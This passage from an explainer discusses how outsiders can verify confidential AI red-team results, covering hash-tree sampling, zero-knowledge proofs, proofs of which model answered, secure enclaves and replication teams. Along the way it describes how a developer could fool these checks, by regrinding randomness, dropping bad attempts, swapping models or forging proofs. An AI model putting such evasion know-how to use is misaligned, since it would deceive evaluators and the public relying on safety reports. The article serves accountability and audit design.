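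The auditor has to choose the sample after the store publishes the final hash, by a method the store can't influence. Some systems save a step by using the final hash to pick the records. A dishonest store could then change a few random numbers, compute a new final hash and check which records it picks, repeating this until the sample contains no false records. A log with 20 false records has about a 1 in 28 chance of passing, so the store would need about 28 tries on average, which a computer could finish in well under a second. An outside source of randomness, such as a lottery draw held the next day, prevents this.

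The auditor also needs a way to recognize a false record. If the store marked a conversation "no leak" and the transcript contains a stranger's address, the auditor can see the error. But if the store rewrote the transcript before committing to it, the auditor would have to compare the transcript with another source, such as the servers' logs.

Sampling can't reveal attempts that the store never logged. The store could run 500 attempts, drop the 100 that went worst and commit to the rest, and all 60 records the auditor sampled would still be genuine. An outside tester can make attempts harder to omit by publishing the planned number beforehand and adding each attempt to the hash tree as it finishes. The developer's usage records also help, because its servers count the requests they receive. If they counted 500 requests during the test and the log has only 400, the difference needs to be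 explained.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a hash tree, somebody still has to read the opened records. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data to anyone. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a toy example. Someone runs a public program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof. Readers can confirm that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but they can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

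Google used this method in March 2026. Its researchers had found a way to reduce the resources a future quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much else. They withheld the circuits, the lists of operations the quantum computer would carry out. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the proof lets third parties verify the claims without learning sensitive details of the attack. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) called this, in principle, a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

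In Google's proof, the secret input is a circuit and the public program is a simulator. The simulator runs the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stops if any answer is wrong. It also counts the operations and qubits, the basic memory units of a quantum computer, and checks them against published limits. For one of the two circuits, the limits were 17 million operations and 1,175 qubits. A circuit that gave a wrong answer for 1 input in 3,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing. The proof therefore does not rule out rare errors, but the attack can tolerate them.

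The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. Google's headline estimate, that an early quantum computer could break a key in as little as nine minutes, also depends on how fast and reliable such machines turn out to be, which no one can prove with a simulator.

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits, a security company, published a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure, including zero uses of a resource-intensive operation that Google's circuits needed at least 2.1 million times. The company had exploited programming errors in Google's simulator to make a bad circuit pass. Google's original software accepted the forged proof, which was cryptographically indistinguishable from a genuine one. Google has since fixed the errors, which did not affect its scientific claims.

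In both cases, the cryptography had worked as intended and showed that a particular program had accepted a secret input. That result supported a conclusion about quantum attacks only if the program tested the right thing, and readers needed outside experts to check whether it did. Google made that check possible by publishing the program.

PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers matched and then improved on Google's hidden circuits within two months. This reproduction makes Google's claim far more credible than the proof alone did, but it also shows that withholding the circuits delayed others very little.

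A developer could use the same method for a red-team count. The secret input would be the 400 transcripts, and the public program would check them against the published hash tree, apply the judging rule and report 12 leaks. Readers could be sure that the count followed from the committed transcripts. They would still depend on the judging rule, which has to be a program because a proof can't include two people reading replies. A simple program can look for a known customer's address, but most red-team judging needs another AI model, which brings the errors and disagreements of automated judges. The proof would also have to cover that model's calculations, which is much harder.

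A zero-knowledge proof might reveal too much about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, which the public knows about mainly through government confirmation. The statement being proved has to be public, so the companies would have to name the method they can break.

### Proving which model answered

Users of a hosted model can't see which model runs on the server. The developer might switch to a cheaper model when demand is high, or an evaluator might test one version while customers get another. In either case, even an accurate red-team report would describe a different model from the one customers are using.

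Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduces a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first commits to the model's weights, then attaches to each response a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. An evaluator could collect these proofs during a test, and customers could later check that their own responses have proofs for the same commitment.

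Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs that Anthropic measured on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (word fragments) per second on one H100, a data-center chip |
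| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra work compared with running the model normally | About 72 times per chip, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, whereas FlashProve needs about nine seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites another recent system that handles 86 to 174 tokens per minute on one machine, and concludes that proofs now take little computation to check but still take a lot to produce.

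At these speeds, a developer could generate proofs for a small red-team exercise but not for all of its traffic. If each of the store's 400 conversations ran to 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove them all in about an hour. The proofs would fill 7.5 gigabytes, and an auditor could check them in about two hours. Gray Swan's November contest had 5.7 million attempts, and proving them all at the same length would take one H100 more than a year and a half. Evaluators could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of responses, chosen after the developer had sent the responses.

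FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, but providers normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds slightly differently depending on the hardware and software. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions can diverge in long responses, or when the model rates two words almost equally likely. An honest provider would then be unable to prove a response it had given. Attestable, a startup with a competing system, also converts part of the calculation to whole numbers, and limits it to about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

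Anthropic calls its work "intermediate progress." Its team checked the security guarantees with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The Trail of Bits forgery shows why that caveat matters.

Song proposes keeping the provider's normal arithmetic and checking random parts of each calculation, much as the auditor opens 60 of the store's records. The default setting catches a provider that falsifies at least half of the work. Each sample has at least an even chance of exposing the cheating, so 105 samples miss it with probability at most 1 in 2^105. Even if the provider makes 2^64 attempts to find a set of samples that misses the cheating, its chance of success is below one in a trillion. The method uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, or 315 in all.

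A provider could still falsify just under half of the work in every response and pass. This limit is public and adjustable, but lowering it to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The system is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds, even at a lighter setting of 153 samples.

Evaluators with more access can use methods that need less computation. *TOPLOC* describes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations that caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. Song notes that checking such a fingerprint requires the model's weights and the full prompt. Customers of a closed model therefore can't do it, but an evaluator working inside the company might have both. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri,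 Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) builds a hash tree over the calculation and reveals randomly chosen entries, which avoids the hundreds of seconds that a full proof can take.

For red-team reports, the largest gap is in verifying the components around the model, such as instructions and filters. If a proof covered only the weights, a reader couldn't determine whether the testers had attacked Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. Song's commitment includes hidden instructions as well as weights, but the first version leaves out separate filtering models, so a provider would also have to commit to each filter and prove the filter's decisions.

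### Secure computing environments

An outside tester often doesn't want the developer to keep the attack inputs, and the developer often doesn't want the tester to copy the weights. A secure computing environment, also called a trusted execution environment, lets them run the test on a computer that neither can look inside.

The processor encrypts the data in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. Before the test, both sides inspect the program that will run the model, score the responses and release the result. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. Once each side confirms that this is the program they agreed on, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the tester sends the encrypted inputs. The program runs the test, releases only the agreed result (such as "12 successes in 400 attempts") and hashes of the weights and inputs, and then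 deletes the rest.

This avoids most of the extra computation a zero-knowledge proof requires, because the processor runs the model almost as usual, but both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Song, that means trusting the manufacturer's secret keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The method also works only on certain chips, which don't include those Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. A developer with physical control of the computer is well placed to attack it, and noze notes that NVIDIA, which makes the H100, doesn't intend its protections to stop every attack.

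The evidence that this works for frontier models is thin. Noze points to a 2025 design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, but a design doesn't show how a real test would go. A useful pilot would report how much the environment slowed the model, whether the result matched an open run of the same test, and whether specialists managed to extract the weights or the inputs. It could use harmless questions and a model that anyone can download, so that outsiders could repeat the open run.

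Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the scoring program counts refusals as successes, nobody can catch the error by reading the transcripts. The two sides could agree to release a few random transcripts to a third party, or to test the program beforehand on examples with known answers. The program should also report every run. Otherwise, a developer could stop a test that was going badly, start again and publish only the last result.

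### A second team under a confidentiality agreement

None of these tools shows whether a test was sensible, but a second team can judge that if the developer gives it the details and the tested version under a confidentiality agreement. The team can read the original records through managed access, and it also repeats the work.

In Anthropic's search for software flaws, six outside security firms reproduce Claude models' findings, decide whether each flaw is real and rate its severity. Anthropic reported that by November 2 the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2%). Readers can't see most of these flaws, but they know that outside specialists checked the findings and rejected 367.

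The figure covers only the candidates the firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones, so the rate among the rest could be quite different. Confirmed findings also include duplicates of known flaws and flaws that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic hired the firms, which makes them less independent than the maintainers, who have no stake in Claude's reputation. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, a much smaller number, partly because fixes take time. Each fix suggests that someone outside the program took the problem seriously.

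Replication can test judgments as well as facts. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside reviewers had given the same severity rating as Claude for 89% of 198 flaws, and a rating within one level for 98%. If the reviewers saw Claude's rating before choosing their own, their agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are sound. A replication team should write down its own ratings before seeing the original ones.

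A second test of an AI model will rarely give the same count as the first, whereas a software flaw usually either works or doesn't. If the store's assistant really leaks in 3% of independent attempts, a second set of 400 will usually produce between 5 and 19 leaks, so a team that found 7 would have no reason to dispute the original 12. The two sides should agree beforehand on how large a difference would count as a failure to replicate. The second team could reuse the old scenarios to check the count, and also write 40 new ones to check whether the assistant leaks in situations the original tester didn't try.

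The public benefits only if the agreement lets the team report what it found. About 50 organizations received Claude Mythos Preview under confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said its partners had requested. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Anthropic later changed the terms to let these organizations share findings with other companies and the public. Around the same time, US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Cloudflare published findings from its own tests that week.

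While the stricter terms applied, an outsider couldn't tell whether 50 silent organizations agreed with Anthropic's claims, disagreed or hadn't checked them. A replication agreement can avoid this by guaranteeing that the second team will publish, in one sentence, whether it got a similar result, which would reveal nothing about the attack.

The table compares the methods on five questions a reader might ask about a secret result. Only replication helps much with the last question, whether the conclusion follows, because answering it takes judgment as well as calculation.

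| Method | Did someone alter the text later? | Did someone select the results? | Was this the model tested? | Was the judging right? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the report | Answers this | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Hash tree with 60 of 400 records opened | Answers this | Exposes changes to the log, but not attempts left out of it | No help | Checks the opened records | No help |
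| Zero-knowledge proof of a count | Answers this if the proof refers to a published hash | Shows that the count covers the whole committed log, but not unlogged attempts | No help unless the proof includes the model's calculations | Shows that the program applied its rule, but not that the rule is good | No help |
| Proof of which model answered | Answers this for each response | No help | Answers this for the weights, but not for separate filters | No help | No help |
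| Secure computing environment | Answers this for the signed result, if the chip is secure | Helps if the program reports every run | Answers this if the result includes a hash of the weights | Shows that the agreed program did the scoring | No help |
| Second team under a confidentiality agreement | Helps if the team also sees the original records | Helps, because the team runs its own attempts | Helps if the team can confirm the version | Helps if the team reads and judges the transcripts itself | Helps if the team may publish its disagreements |
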